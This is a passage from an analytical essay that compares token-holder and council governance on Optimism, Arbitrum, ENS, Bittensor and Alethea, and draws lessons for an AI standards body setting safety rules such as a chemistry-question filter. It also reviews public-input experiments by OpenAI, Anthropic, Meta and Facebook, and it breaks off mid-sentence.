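Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, has tried most of these arrangements. Delegates of OP token holders sit in the Token House. Until the summer of 2025, a software upgrade needed 76 percent approval there, and a second chamber, the Citizens' House, then had a week to veto it, according to Optimism's *Governor Update Proposal*. One participant complained in a reply to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b* that a veto "isn't shared power", and that citizens should have a say before the vote as well as after it.

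In August 2025 Optimism gave experts the first decision on protocol upgrades. Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process* describes a Developer Advisory Board of seven independent programmers, elected by both houses, who approved or rejected each upgrade. The token holders' delegates then had a week to object, as did three groups in the Citizens' House: companies that run blockchains on Optimism's software, application developers, and end users. Each member of the Citizens' House had one vote.

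Overruling the board required 17 percent of the members in each of two groups, 14 percent in each of three, or 11 percent in each of all four. Delegates could never overrule it alone, however many tokens they had. The same thresholds applied to saving an upgrade the board had rejected, so if nobody reacted, the board's decision stood whether it had approved or rejected the upgrade. Routine maintenance did not go through the board but could still be vetoed.

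Agora's online voting site lists six votes under this system. None produced a veto, and objections never rose above 3.57 percent. This could be because the board made good decisions, because the threat of a veto discouraged bad upgrades, or because hardly anyone was reviewing them. The organisation that runs Optimism's governance came close to the last explanation when it reported low and falling participation in the Citizens' House.

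That report came in June 2026, when the Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* announced that the Citizens' House would pause indefinitely. The foundation also argued that members needed the House's protection less, because Optimism now sells mainly to businesses that can decline an upgrade or run the software themselves. This is a fair point about customers who can leave, such as a hospital that changes assistants because it dislikes a chemistry filter. But the passengers on the underground train are not customers, so they cannot protect themselves by switching.

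The Optimism Foundation then asked the Token House to approve a new operating manual that removed the second chamber's role. The foundation said this required a 51 percent majority in the Token House but no vote by the citizens. The manual passed in July by 22.34 million votes to about 194,000, and token holders also voted to dissolve the Developer Advisory Board. Upgrades now go ahead unless 20 percent of the token vote objects. Previously, a veto by token holders alone needed only 12 percent. As of November 2026, Agora showed 0 percent of the vote objecting to each upgrade under the new threshold.

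The citizens' veto and the expert board both disappeared within a year of the August 2025 reform, and neither had stopped an upgrade on Agora's list. Someone replying to the foundation's announcement warned that governance might now drift towards control by the rich. But token holders may not have gained much power, since the foundation is listed as the author of every proposal. In *Petition*, a delegates' petition, getty.gfxlabs.eth had already complained that neither house could carry out its decisions in code and that both relied on the foundation even to create proposals. A 2025 upgrade gave the Token House some enforceable powers, but a chamber still can't check the foundation if the foundation decides whether that chamber meets.

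### Arbitrum's twelve signers

An elected security council of 12 people jointly controls Arbitrum's software. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of them to sign any action. In a security emergency they can change any software without delay, but must later publish a report explaining what they did and why. They can also make routine upgrades without a token holders' vote, but only after a wait of more than 11 days. Routine upgrades used to require seven signatures, and ChainSecurity reviewed the code that raised the threshold to nine.

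Token holders take at least 42 days to change the software themselves, from the first opinion poll to execution. That includes a deliberate delay after the vote so that users who object can withdraw their money. Such delays work less well for a safety rule, because most of the people the rule protects have no comparable way to leave.

Token holders elect six of the council's 12 members each year, and members serve for two years, up from one before 2026. Token holders can remove a member early, but only if five-sixths of the votes cast support removal and at least 10 percent of eligible tokens support it or abstain. Nine council members can also remove a colleague.

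The council's emergency power faced a serious test in April 2026. A thief had taken about $292 million from Kelp, a financial service, through a bridge (a program that moves tokens between blockchains), and some of the money was on Arbitrum. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), the council froze 30,766 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $71 million, on the night of 20 April. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed a contract so that it could send a transaction as though it were the thief, moved the ether to an address from which only a further governance decision could release it, and restored the original code.

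Most people who replied to the notice were grateful, because a vote would have taken weeks and the thief could have moved the money in minutes. One of them, Robby Greenfield, compared the freeze with the lending service Aave's response to the same theft, which he thought was too slow because Aave's members had to vote. But he also pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses the contract, not just a thief's. Others asked what counts as an emergency, whether the authorities had requested the freeze, and what would prevent abuse. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) quotes the council's statement that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity.

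The constitution doesn't answer these questions well. Its example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability that could compromise one of Arbitrum's own blockchains, but the stolen money was on Arbitrum because of a flaw elsewhere. The wording "such as" leaves room for other emergencies, so the freeze may well have been allowed. But the council itself decided that it was, and the same wording could be used to justify a less popular freeze.

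Token holders voted on the decision only later, and only on part of it. In May, they held a preliminary vote on where the money should go, not on whether the council should have frozen it. ForkLog reports that 90.96 percent supported sending it to a fund for the victims and about 9 percent abstained. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* notes that most of the long formal procedure still lay ahead.

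By then, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, which they blamed for the theft, had also claimed the money. On 1 May, their lawyers had served a notice to stop Arbitrum from moving it. A court later let the vote go ahead, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. The claim on the frozen ether was possible only because the council had acted. Voters who review an emergency decision weeks later can't simply choose between accepting it and undoing it.

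### Who elects the people who must say no?

Arbitrum's token holders elect its council, which is better than letting the council appoint itself. But experts elected by token holders aren't a separate check on them if a few holders control the election. How much influence a large investor has over the result depends on the voting method.

At Arbitrum, each token counts for one candidate, and the six candidates with the most votes win. Suppose an investor has just over two-sevenths of the votes, or 28.6 percent, and splits them between two candidates. Each gets more than one-seventh. To shut one of them out, everyone else would have to give five candidates more than a seventh each, and they don't have enough votes. The investor is therefore sure of two seats. The same calculation holds for any number of seats:

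share needed to be sure of k of the six seats = more than k/7

After two elections, this investor has at least four allies among the 12 members. Since nine must sign, these four can block every action, including the repair of a dangerous flaw. Controlling nine seats is much harder. To be sure of them, the investor needs more than 71.4 percent of the votes in one election, which guarantees five seats, and more than 57.1 percent in the other, which guarantees four.

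The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three people on the council, which would prevent both outcomes if voters knew about every connection. Members also receive $5,000 a month in Arbitrum's token, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Members*, so even a member with no powerful backer has a reason to care about the token's price.

The naming service ENS has a much narrower council, whose members can only cancel malicious proposals that have won a vote. In June 2026 the ENS co-founder Nick Johnson controlled about half of the delegated votes and used them to block the council's renewal. The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* reports that he cast roughly 80 percent of the votes. Johnson could therefore decide whether the council continued, even though his votes were the ones it was most likely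 to need to check.

Johnson said he wanted a council, but not with those members. One of them had called a treasury plan that Johnson supported "the equivalent of treasury capture" and promised to prepare a veto. This gives Johnson a possible motive, but that alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

ENS then held an election for a new council. Under the rules published by katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, voters ranked the candidates, and in each pairing the candidate preferred by voters with more tokens won. Anyone with more than half of the votes cast could therefore decide every pairing and fill all eight seats. Under Arbitrum's method, the same person would be sure of only three of six seats.

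Johnson won a seat on the council. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* points out that he also wrote the proposal that gave the council its power and controlled much of the vote on it. But the winners included Alex Netto, one of the sharpest critics of the treasury plan, so we can't assume Johnson filled the council with followers. Five members must agree to cancel a proposal, so he can't cancel one alone.

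Another winner, Pablo Sabbatella, has also served on the security councils of Arbitrum and Optimism. Experienced people are useful in an emergency, and there aren't many of them. An AI standards body would probably have the same difficulty, since the few researchers who understand a filter may sit on the expert panel, advise delegates and work for the filter's developers. Three nominally separate bodies could then depend on much the same friends and employers.

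The power to change election rules matters too. L2BEAT's *Governance Review 97* reports that during Optimism's security council election in June 2026, the foundation stopped counting some inactive delegates' votes towards the quorum and kept the election open. It makes sense to ignore delegates who have never voted, but the foundation made the change while people were voting. Arbitrum's constitution forbids token holders from intervening through proposals in an election that has begun. An AI standards body should adopt such a ban and apply it to its own staff as well.

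### A panel with hours, an electorate with weeks

Suppose nurses report that the strict chemistry cut-off is blocking urgent questions, and a panel suspends it. The looser cut-off then applies until token holders can vote. If they need 42 days, as at Arbitrum, assistants will answer 1,050 more dangerous questions in the meantime and refuse 798,000 fewer harmless ones. Voters can then restore the strict cut-off, but they can't take back the 1,050 answers. Their decision hardly matters if the panel can declare another emergency the next morning and suspend the cut-off again.

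Emergencies can also call for a stricter rule. If someone finds a rewording that gets past the filter, the panel might block all chemistry questions until engineers fix the filter. This would stop the dangerous answers but also block almost a million harmless questions a day. Even a panel that nobody has captured might keep the block too long if it fears blame for an attack.

Requiring more signatures makes capture harder, but it slows the panel down. Suppose each of 12 members has an independent 80 percent chance of answering the phone within an hour. A panel that needs seven signatures could then reach enough members within the hour in 98 percent of emergencies, but one that needs nine could do so in only 79 percent. Arbitrum's signers change the software themselves, while an AI panel would have to rely on developers to change their filters. Developers would need to have agreed in advance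 to act within hours, preferably in a contract with penalties.

The ENS council is a better model than Arbitrum's for limiting such power, though it has a simpler job. ENS (2026) lists the conditions for cancelling a proposal, such as a vote won with a flash loan or by fraud, and excludes proposals that are merely unpopular. The council has two days between the vote and its execution, and it can't write a replacement or move money. Unless the DAO votes to extend the council's power, it runs out in July 2028, and anyone can then remove it. An earlier text by ENS DAO explains that a vote to abolish the council wouldn't be enough protection, because a captured council could cancel that vote too.

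For a chemistry rule, similar limits would look like this:

- The standard lists the emergencies in advance, for example a repeatable test in which a rewording gets past the filter, or reports from several poison-control centres that it is blocking their staff.
- The panel can switch only to a setting that the usual procedure has already approved. It can't invent a new cut-off on a Saturday night.
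- Every measure ends after 14 days unless voters renew it. If the panel has wrongly loosened the filter, this allows 350 extra dangerous answers instead of 1,050. It also requires a faster vote than Arbitrum's.
- The panel can't declare a second emergency on the same facts.
- It publishes its evidence, and how each member voted, within three days, holding back only details that would help an attacker. Arbitrum's constitution asks for a report "at an appropriate time", which could be after the vote.
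- No single token holder or developer can end the panel's mandate or choose most of its members.

If the flaw is still there on day 14 and too few people vote, the automatic deadline ends the suspension and the faulty filter comes back. Letting the suspension continue without a vote would make a temporary power permanent whenever voters lost interest. A reasonable compromise is to decide, long before an emergency, which approved setting applies if the vote falls short of a quorum. That choice depends on how many needless refusals are worth accepting to stop one dangerous answer, so whoever normally sets that number should make it.

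## What happened when AI networks put their own rules to token holders?

Some blockchain networks organise AI work, whereas Optimism and Arbitrum mostly move money and run other people's programs. Two of these AI networks have let token holders or their delegates vote on rules. Bittensor let its most-backed delegates vote on changes to the network, but later removed that vote. Alethea, whose users create AI characters, held a token-holder vote on a constitution that included rules on acceptable content, and 17 accounts voted.

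### Bittensor's Senate

Bittensor consists of subnets, each organised around a task such as training a language model. People called miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays both in newly created tokens. The main token is TAO, and each subnet also has its own token. Holders can stake TAO with a validator, who then acts as their delegate.

At first, whoever held a single private key, called sudo, could change anything in the Bittensor network. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes the system that replaced this. Three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, known as the Triumvirate, wrote proposals, and a Senate of up to 12 of the most-backed delegates voted on them. A proposal took effect only if more than half of the Senate approved it and a member of the Triumvirate then closed the vote.

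An attacker who stole one employee's key would also have needed a Senate majority, which was an improvement on a single key. But the Senate could only accept or refuse what the foundation wrote, and the foundation could let an approved proposal lapse by not closing the vote.

Bittensor described the Senate as the first stage in handing the network from the foundation to its community. By mid-2026 the Senate no longer existed. Bittensor's *Governance* says that developers have removed its voting program, there is no on-chain vote, and the Triumvirate holds the sudo power directly. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a set of disclosures about the project, adds that any two of the three members can upgrade the blockchain and that the foundation hasn't disclosed who they are. Staking still lets holders steer new tokens towards a subnet but gives them no vote on the rules.

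This arrangement does badly on two of the four tests for a rule-making body, because token holders have no vote and can't remove the deciders. It does better on openness. NewReleases' *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v452*, an upgrade notice from late August 2026, explains how anyone can rebuild the new code and compare it with what the Triumvirate is about to sign. Bittensor's release notes often give reasons for the changes, but outsiders can't find out which people approved them.

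### Covenant AI sells up

On 10 April 2026, Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that his company was leaving Bittensor and called the network's decentralisation "theatre". Covenant ran three of the network's subnets. A month earlier, more than 70 contributors to one of them had finished training Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Mechanism* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, lists Covenant's charges against Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder. Covenant alleged that he had:

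- suspended payments of new tokens to its subnets without any community process
- overruled moderation decisions on his own
- retired parts of the infrastructure without consensus
- used large sales of his own tokens to apply economic pressure
- kept effective control of the Triumvirate.

Steeves answered two days later. He called the exit a "deep betrayal" and insisted that Bittensor was more decentralised than its critics acknowledged.

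Outsiders can't easily settle the most serious charge. According to Blockworks, Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, so he no longer held the office that would have explained such control. Publishing the names of the three keyholders, and who appointed them, would have helped to confirm or refute the charge. Buchanan and Keohane hold that outsiders may presume the worst of an institution that keeps withholding such information. That seems fair here, because the names wouldn't help anyone attack an AI system.

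The charges wouldn't establish capture even if they were all true. Steeves may have served the other token holders if he stopped the payments because Covenant was abusing the system, but if he did it to silence a critic, he used the network's money for his own ends. Carpenter and Moss's test depends on that difference, and a published reason for the suspension would have given people something to check.

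Reports differ on how far TAO's price fell. BlockEden.xyz puts the fall at about 25 percent, from $337 to $253 within 12 hours, and cites headlines that give 15, 23 and 25 percent. *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token* (Miller, 2026), using data from the price tracker CoinGecko, reports that TAO fell from $337 to $284, or about 16 percent, and then recovered to $292, down 9 percent over 24 hours. Miller wrote on the day of the exit, so the price may have fallen further afterwards, but that wouldn't fully explain the gap, because both accounts cover the first few hours.

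Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10.2 million, while BlockEden.xyz puts the loss in TAO's total market value at nearly $900 million. Investors evidently reacted to more than the sale. They may have believed the charges, or just worried about losing three productive subnets.

### Who can afford to leave?

Four days after the exit, Bittensor's developers proposed a new rule about who owns a subnet. Leaving can therefore put pressure on a network that offers no vote, but it worked for Covenant because Covenant was large. A protest sale of ten TAO, worth about $3,400, would have gone unnoticed. Covenant's tokens were worth about $12.5 million at the $337 price, and even Covenant may have given up more than $2 million by selling as the price fell.

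The new rule did not change the Triumvirate. It lets people lock up a subnet's tokens to earn a score called conviction. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. Once a subnet is more than a year old and total conviction exceeds 10 percent of its outstanding tokens, the account with the most conviction becomes the owner. A challenger's conviction reaches about 63 percent of the locked amount after 43 days and 86 percent after 86 days, while tokens locked for the current owner's main account count in full immediately.

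In August, developers changed the threshold so that a single account must reach 18 percent. At July's rate, a challenger who permanently locked 20 percent of the relevant tokens would need about 99 days to reach that threshold, and would still have to beat the owner's score. This protects subnets from sudden takeovers but also favours owners and rich investors. BlockEden.xyz points out that Steeves and other early insiders could earn the highest scores if they hold the most tokens.

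### Sixteen votes out of 32

Bittensor also plans to bring voting back. The plan wasn't a response to Covenant, because a programmer known as l0r1s had submitted the first code in November 2025. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change to review. Two votes against, or no decision in time, end it.
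3. Up to 32 reviewers can then object. Sixteen seats go to the eligible accounts with the most stake, and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
4. If at least 75 percent of reviewers approve, the change takes effect at once. If at least 51 percent vote against it, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the review ends.

TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reports on an earlier, worse draft, under which the foundation would have controlled most of the proposers and the review would have started at one hour. The review now starts at 24 hours and can extend to two days as objections come in. Taostats' *Governance* (2026), a summary for ordinary users, gives the review period as 48 hours. A reviewer who relied on it could arrive on the second day to find the change already in effect.

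The number of reviewers needed to cancel a change depends on what the 51 percent is a share of. If it were a share of the votes cast, one objector could cancel a change while everybody else was asleep. But l0r1s (2025), in *Governance*, explains that the program records the eligible voters when the review opens and keeps that list as the basis for the thresholds. The 51 percent is therefore a share of all eligible reviewers, including those who don't vote. With 32 separate members:

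0.51 × 32 = 16.32, so 17 must vote against

If all 16 of the largest stakers object, they are one vote short and need at least one of the 16 subnet owners to join them. The subnet owners likewise need at least one of the stakers.

An account that qualifies for both groups counts only once, which changes the result.

| Accounts in both groups | Reviewers | Votes needed to cancel | Votes needed to fast-track | Can one group cancel alone? |
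|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 17 | 24 | No |
| 1 | 31 | 16 | 24 | Yes, if all 16 agree |
| 3 | 29 | 15 | 22 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| 8 | 24 | 13 | 18 | Yes, with three votes to spare |

A single shared account is enough to give each group its own veto. However, the program compares accounts rather than people, so a company that keeps its stake in one account and its subnet in another could hold a seat in each group and vote twice.

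Absent reviewers make cancelling a change harder, because an absence has nearly the same effect as a yes vote. If 10 of the 32 reviewers miss the review, 17 of the remaining 22, or 77 percent, must object.

### Buying a seat and keeping one

All 32 reviewers would get their seats through money. The plan protects the stakers' seats from a flash loan like the one at Beanstalk by ranking accounts on a moving average of their holdings and requiring about 30 days of measurements before an account is eligible. These rules would slow a patient buyer but not stop one. An investor could also win a subnet through conviction and then claim a reviewer's seat if the subnet's token price was high enough. Miners, ordinary token holders and people who use the AI models would have no seats of their own.

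Removing the Triumvirate would be even harder. Bittensor would appoint and replace its members through the same procedure as any other privileged change, so a proposer would have to submit the replacement and two of the three members would have to approve it. Any two members could keep all three in office, even if all 32 reviewers wanted them out. Reviewers could block an appointment but not propose one.

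This would still be better than the present system, because the Triumvirate could no longer act alone once the reviewers were in place. Bittensor acknowledges that the review adds no check until the two groups have members.

### Still three keys

In May 2026, Steeves presented a schedule for launching on-chain governance that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Developers merged the code into a development branch on 9 June. But Bittensor's plan, last updated on 3 August, still listed the system as undeployed, and the upgrade notice from late August still needed the Triumvirate's signatures. In early October, Blockworks still found no voting program in the software that runs the network.

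The 11 November version of Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists releases up to October 2026 and others still to come, but none of them introduces the planned system. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports a promise to deliver it before the end of 2026, and Blockworks gives a later target, about December 2027, for decentralising the whole protocol. The earlier deadline has already slipped, so sceptics have good reason to wait for the release.

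Even if the system arrives on time, its votes will be about software and money, not acceptable AI behaviour. The upgrades since July have changed how subnets divide new tokens, who can own a subnet and how validators trade. None specifies which questions a model such as Covenant-72B must refuse. Bittensor's rules for choosing an owner would work the same way even if that model explained how to make a poison gas.

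The planned system could at most cut off a subnet's money. TAO Daily reports that proposers could start votes on ending payments to subnets that clearly abuse the system. Someone could try to use that power against a subnet with a dangerous model, but the reviewers might own tokens that gain from the model's success. Ending the payments also wouldn't remove a model people had already downloaded.

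Bittensor therefore helps show who controls a token network, but it is poor evidence of whether token holders make good safety rules. Its history is most relevant to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, because founders who give outsiders a vote can later remove it if they keep control of the underlying system. The outsiders need some power that the founders can't withdraw alone.

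### Seventeen voters write a constitution

Alethea's token holders voted on what AI characters may do. Alethea's AI Protocol is a set of smart contracts for creating and trading these characters, and anyone who holds its ALI token belongs to the AI Protocol Institute, which governs the protocol. The institute's *Inaugural Vote for the Constitution of the AI Protocol* gives the text of the constitution, which has seven short articles.

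Article 6 comes closest to an AI safety rule. It condemns sexual exploitation and harassment of anyone, and several kinds of content featuring minors, including sexual material and simulated parental abuse. Offenders may be suspended or permanently banned. Hardly anyone would object to those aims, but the article's heading also requires that no children be "impacted negatively", which could cover almost anything. An AI character that discusses drug overdoses with a 15-year-old might save her life or upset her. The constitution names only the token holders as a whole to decide which of these matters more.

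Other articles were drafted carelessly. The "Severability Doctrine" article requires users to obey local law and is meant to relieve contractors and others of liability if users break it. It doesn't address severability, the principle that the rest of a document survives if a court strikes out one part. The emergency article refers to the interests of members of the "AI Protocol Foundation", although the governing body is the Institute. A lawyer would probably have caught both problems before the vote.

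Voting opened on 23 December 2022, the day the proposal was created, and closed on 30 December. The 17 accounts cast 4.1 million ALI, an average of about 241,000 each. An account with more than 2.05 million would have decided the result alone. Even if all 17 had held equal amounts, nine could have decided it. The accounts may also have belonged to fewer than 17 people, since one person can open several.

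The preamble begins "We, the People", but only token holders could vote, and they lose that right when they sell. Article 5 applies to anyone who uses the protocol's services, so users without tokens must obey rules they had no vote on. The vote therefore fails even the narrow all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people bound by a rule. The children Article 6 is supposed to protect had even less influence.

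### From a vote to a list of keywords

Enforcement depends on documents and software that came after the vote. Alethea's *Protocol Governance* explains that the terms of service and community guidelines are based on founding documents that token holders approved. When a user breaks the rules, a filter can block them from creating a character, getting a reply to a message or saving a profile.

Alethea lists nine error messages for such refusals, and all refer to detected keywords or keywords that break the guidelines. This suggests that Alethea built a filter, but it doesn't show how often the filter stops harmful content or whether it matches what the voters wanted. Alethea doesn't name the people who choose the keywords. If they put "nerve agent" on the list, the filter would block the toxicology student and miss a poisoner who used a different term. The constitution would let them include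 or omit the term, so whoever writes the list has more influence over daily use than the 17 accounts did.

Token holders could regain some of that influence by voting on difficult cases. Alethea allows votes on content in a "gray area" through Snapshot, a platform where people vote without paying blockchain fees, but gives no example of such a vote. A week-long ballot would be too slow for most disputes about a chatbot's answer, though it could work for deciding whether to allow a whole category of content.

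None of this establishes capture. The rules against exploiting children serve a clear public interest, and there is no evidence that anyone bought votes to weaken them. But the low turnout would have made that easy, because an opponent needed just over 4.1 million tokens to outvote everyone who took part.

Delysium's *Governance Programs* outlines a way to combine such votes with expert oversight. Delysium, a network for AI agents, would let its community vote on policies and report suspicious agents. Committees of specialists in AI, blockchain, cybersecurity and ethics would oversee particular parts of the network, give guidance, and pass concerns between the community and Delysium's team. Delysium calls these committees "security councils", but it doesn't give them the emergency powers that Arbitrum's council has.

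This is only a design, and Delysium doesn't explain who would appoint the experts, who could remove them, or whether they could stop an agent they considered dangerous. If Delysium's team made the appointments and could ignore the committees' advice, the committees would be less independent than Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts at least bind the company.

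## Who is left out, and can the affected public be brought in?

If token holders, delegates and experts set the chemistry rule, many of the people it affects would have no say, like the children in Alethea's constitution. The train passengers are the most obvious example. People without savings can't buy tokens, and delegates have little reason to win over people who have no votes to assign. Someone poisoned by a person who had an assistant's help might learn about the rule only afterwards.

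An overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for speakers of languages that developers test less thoroughly. The strict cut-off refuses about 2 percent of a million questions a day. Suppose 20,000 of the million are in Bengali, and a filter tested mainly in English refuses 10 percent of them. The refusal rate for everyone else is then 1.8 percent, and a panel that sees only the overall figure will not notice the gap.

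Even regular users can be left out. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, in *Inclusive.AI*, give the example of Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people identify what is in front of a camera. When the app introduced an AI feature, it stopped describing people in pictures and didn't ask its users first. Blind users protested publicly because they had relied on those descriptions, though a sighted person might see the change as a reasonable privacy rule.

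### A nurse, a CEO and four ways to vote

Inclusive.AI was one of ten experiments in public input that OpenAI funded in 2023. It recruited people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. Half of its 183 participants lived in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The participants weren't typical of the people AI companies overlook, since 73 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 52 percent used an AI assistant almost every day.

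The participants looked at a picture that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the words "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed it with a chatbot and could then discuss it with each other. Finally, they voted on what the model should do when a request doesn't specify what people look like. The four options were to keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

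The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. Two groups ranked the options and two used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option uses more tokens than the last. In one group of each pair, every member got the same number of voting tokens. In the other, a fifth of the members, called "early adopters", got 80 percent of the tokens, so each had 16 times as many as an ordinary member.

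Sharma and colleagues report that different voting systems produced different winners, but their figures for the first 102 participants show a smaller effect. On average, all four groups gave the largest share of their tokens, 30 to 34 percent, to tracking preferences. The voting method did change the second-place option, which was tags under quadratic voting and additional user information under ranking.

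Unequal shares had no significant effect on how these 102 people divided their tokens, but they could still be harmful. The analysis gives each person equal weight. In a real count, the early adopters' choices would have 16 times the weight of other people's, so early adopters would be more likely to get what they want.

Unequal shares also made people less confident in the process. Participants with unequal shares agreed more strongly, by almost a point on a five-point scale, that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes, and they found the process less decisive. Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranking, but the researchers report no comparable effect of equal shares on fairness. Overall, participants rated quadratic voting with equal shares as the most democratic.

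These results are suggestive at best. The survey produced 23 ratings, so testing each one for effects of the voting method and the token shares takes 46 comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance. Each participant also saw only one system, and someone who had tried both might have felt more strongly about having one-sixteenth as many votes as a neighbour.

There is no sign that OpenAI had agreed to follow the result. Participants still rated their confidence that their contributions would be used appropriately at 6.1 out of 7 on average, though one was "skeptical though that developers will do the right thing". Allen and colleagues criticise Inclusive.AI and similar projects for using blockchains only to carry votes. A blockchain could also keep a permanent record of the principles behind each model and any changes to them, which would at least let participants check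 whether their votes had any effect.

### Facebook needed 300 million votes

Facebook gave every user a vote on its site rules. According to the privacy group EPIC, a proposed change went to a vote if at least 7,000 users commented on it. The result bound Facebook only if more than 30 percent of active users took part, and turnout in the 2009 and 2012 votes was far below that.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
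|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | More than 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | About 300 million |

In 2009, about 75 percent of voters preferred Facebook's new documents to the old ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook waived the turnout threshold and adopted the new documents. It did not follow the majority when voters disagreed with it. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012), Facebook didn't listen to its users in the June 2012 vote. In December 2012, 88 percent voted to keep the existing documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones anyway, as its vice president Elliot Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

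The December changes also abolished the votes. Facebook had argued that the system encouraged people to write many comments rather than good ones. The 7,000-comment rule probably did have that effect, but Facebook could have changed the rule and kept the votes.

eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that growth had made it too easy to trigger a vote and harder to make one count. The trigger stayed at 7,000 comments, while the number of votes required rose from 60 million to about 300 million. The December vote lasted seven days, so reaching the threshold would have taken about 500 votes a second, day and night.

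A turnout threshold can also reward people for not voting. Suppose 29 percent of users vote against a company's proposal and another 2 percent support it. If the supporters vote, turnout reaches 31 percent and the company has to drop the proposal. If they don't, turnout is only 29 percent and the company can go ahead. The company benefits in the same way if it advertises the vote badly.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a user. DW noted criticism of Facebook's definition of an active user, which didn't necessarily require a visit to facebook.com. A broad definition makes the company look bigger to advertisers and its users' votes less likely to bind it.

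The threshold addressed a real problem, which is that people who vote on a website's terms of service are unusual, so the 668,872 who voted may not have represented the other billion users. Lowering the threshold to a million votes wouldn't have fixed this, and it would have made fake accounts more useful. A random sample would have needed far fewer people. If 88 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen users had opposed the changes, Facebook could have been fairly sure that between 86 and 90 percent of all users did, assuming nearly everyone it chose had answered.

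### What AI companies do with the answers

AI companies have mostly consulted samples of people rather than holding open votes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

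Neither exercise gave the public a right to approve anything. Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, notes that a small team inside Anthropic wrote the constitution published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself. The interviews also reached only people who already used Claude, so non-users were still left out.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that led to changes in the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to an AI model. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's models ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI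 reviewed internally.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking was trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the document. OpenAI also chose the requests, accepted only people who could read English, and didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant.

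The method would work particularly badly for the chemistry cut-off, because participants judged each answer separately, without weighing one principle against another. Most people would probably object if an assistant refused to help a toxicology student, and object even more if it helped a poisoner. Those reactions don't show how many needless refusals people would accept to prevent one dangerous answer.

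OpenAI was also less willing to change its higher-level rules, which include the hard limits on catastrophic risks and physical harm. A rule about poison gas would belong among those limits, so the public had the least influence on the rules most like the chemistry rule.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, but a group drawn from departments such as research, safety and law has the final say. Public feedback is one of several things the group considers.

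Meta has consulted larger groups. In 2022 it held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and it later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into a consortium of several companies. A consortium could be useful for a shared standard because the companies would at least hear the same answers.

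There is no evidence that any of these exercises bound the company that ran it. Of the company experiments covered here, only Facebook's votes came with a promise to follow the result, and Facebook set the condition so high that it never had to keep that promise.

### A council for Washington and an assembly for the world

Two proposals from 2026 would give the public a more formal role. Under Frazier's, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would pick three constitutions for federal contractors to choose from. Later councils could keep, amend or replace earlier choices.

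Letting companies choose among three constitutions weakens the council. If the constitutions contain the strict, middle and loose chemistry cut-offs respectively, every developer can pick the loose one. The council's real power would then be to decide how permissive the loosest constitution can be. It could avoid this by requiring the same safety limits in all three and letting them differ on less dangerous matters, such as how an assistant discusses politics.

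Landemore's plan covers the whole world and has three stages:

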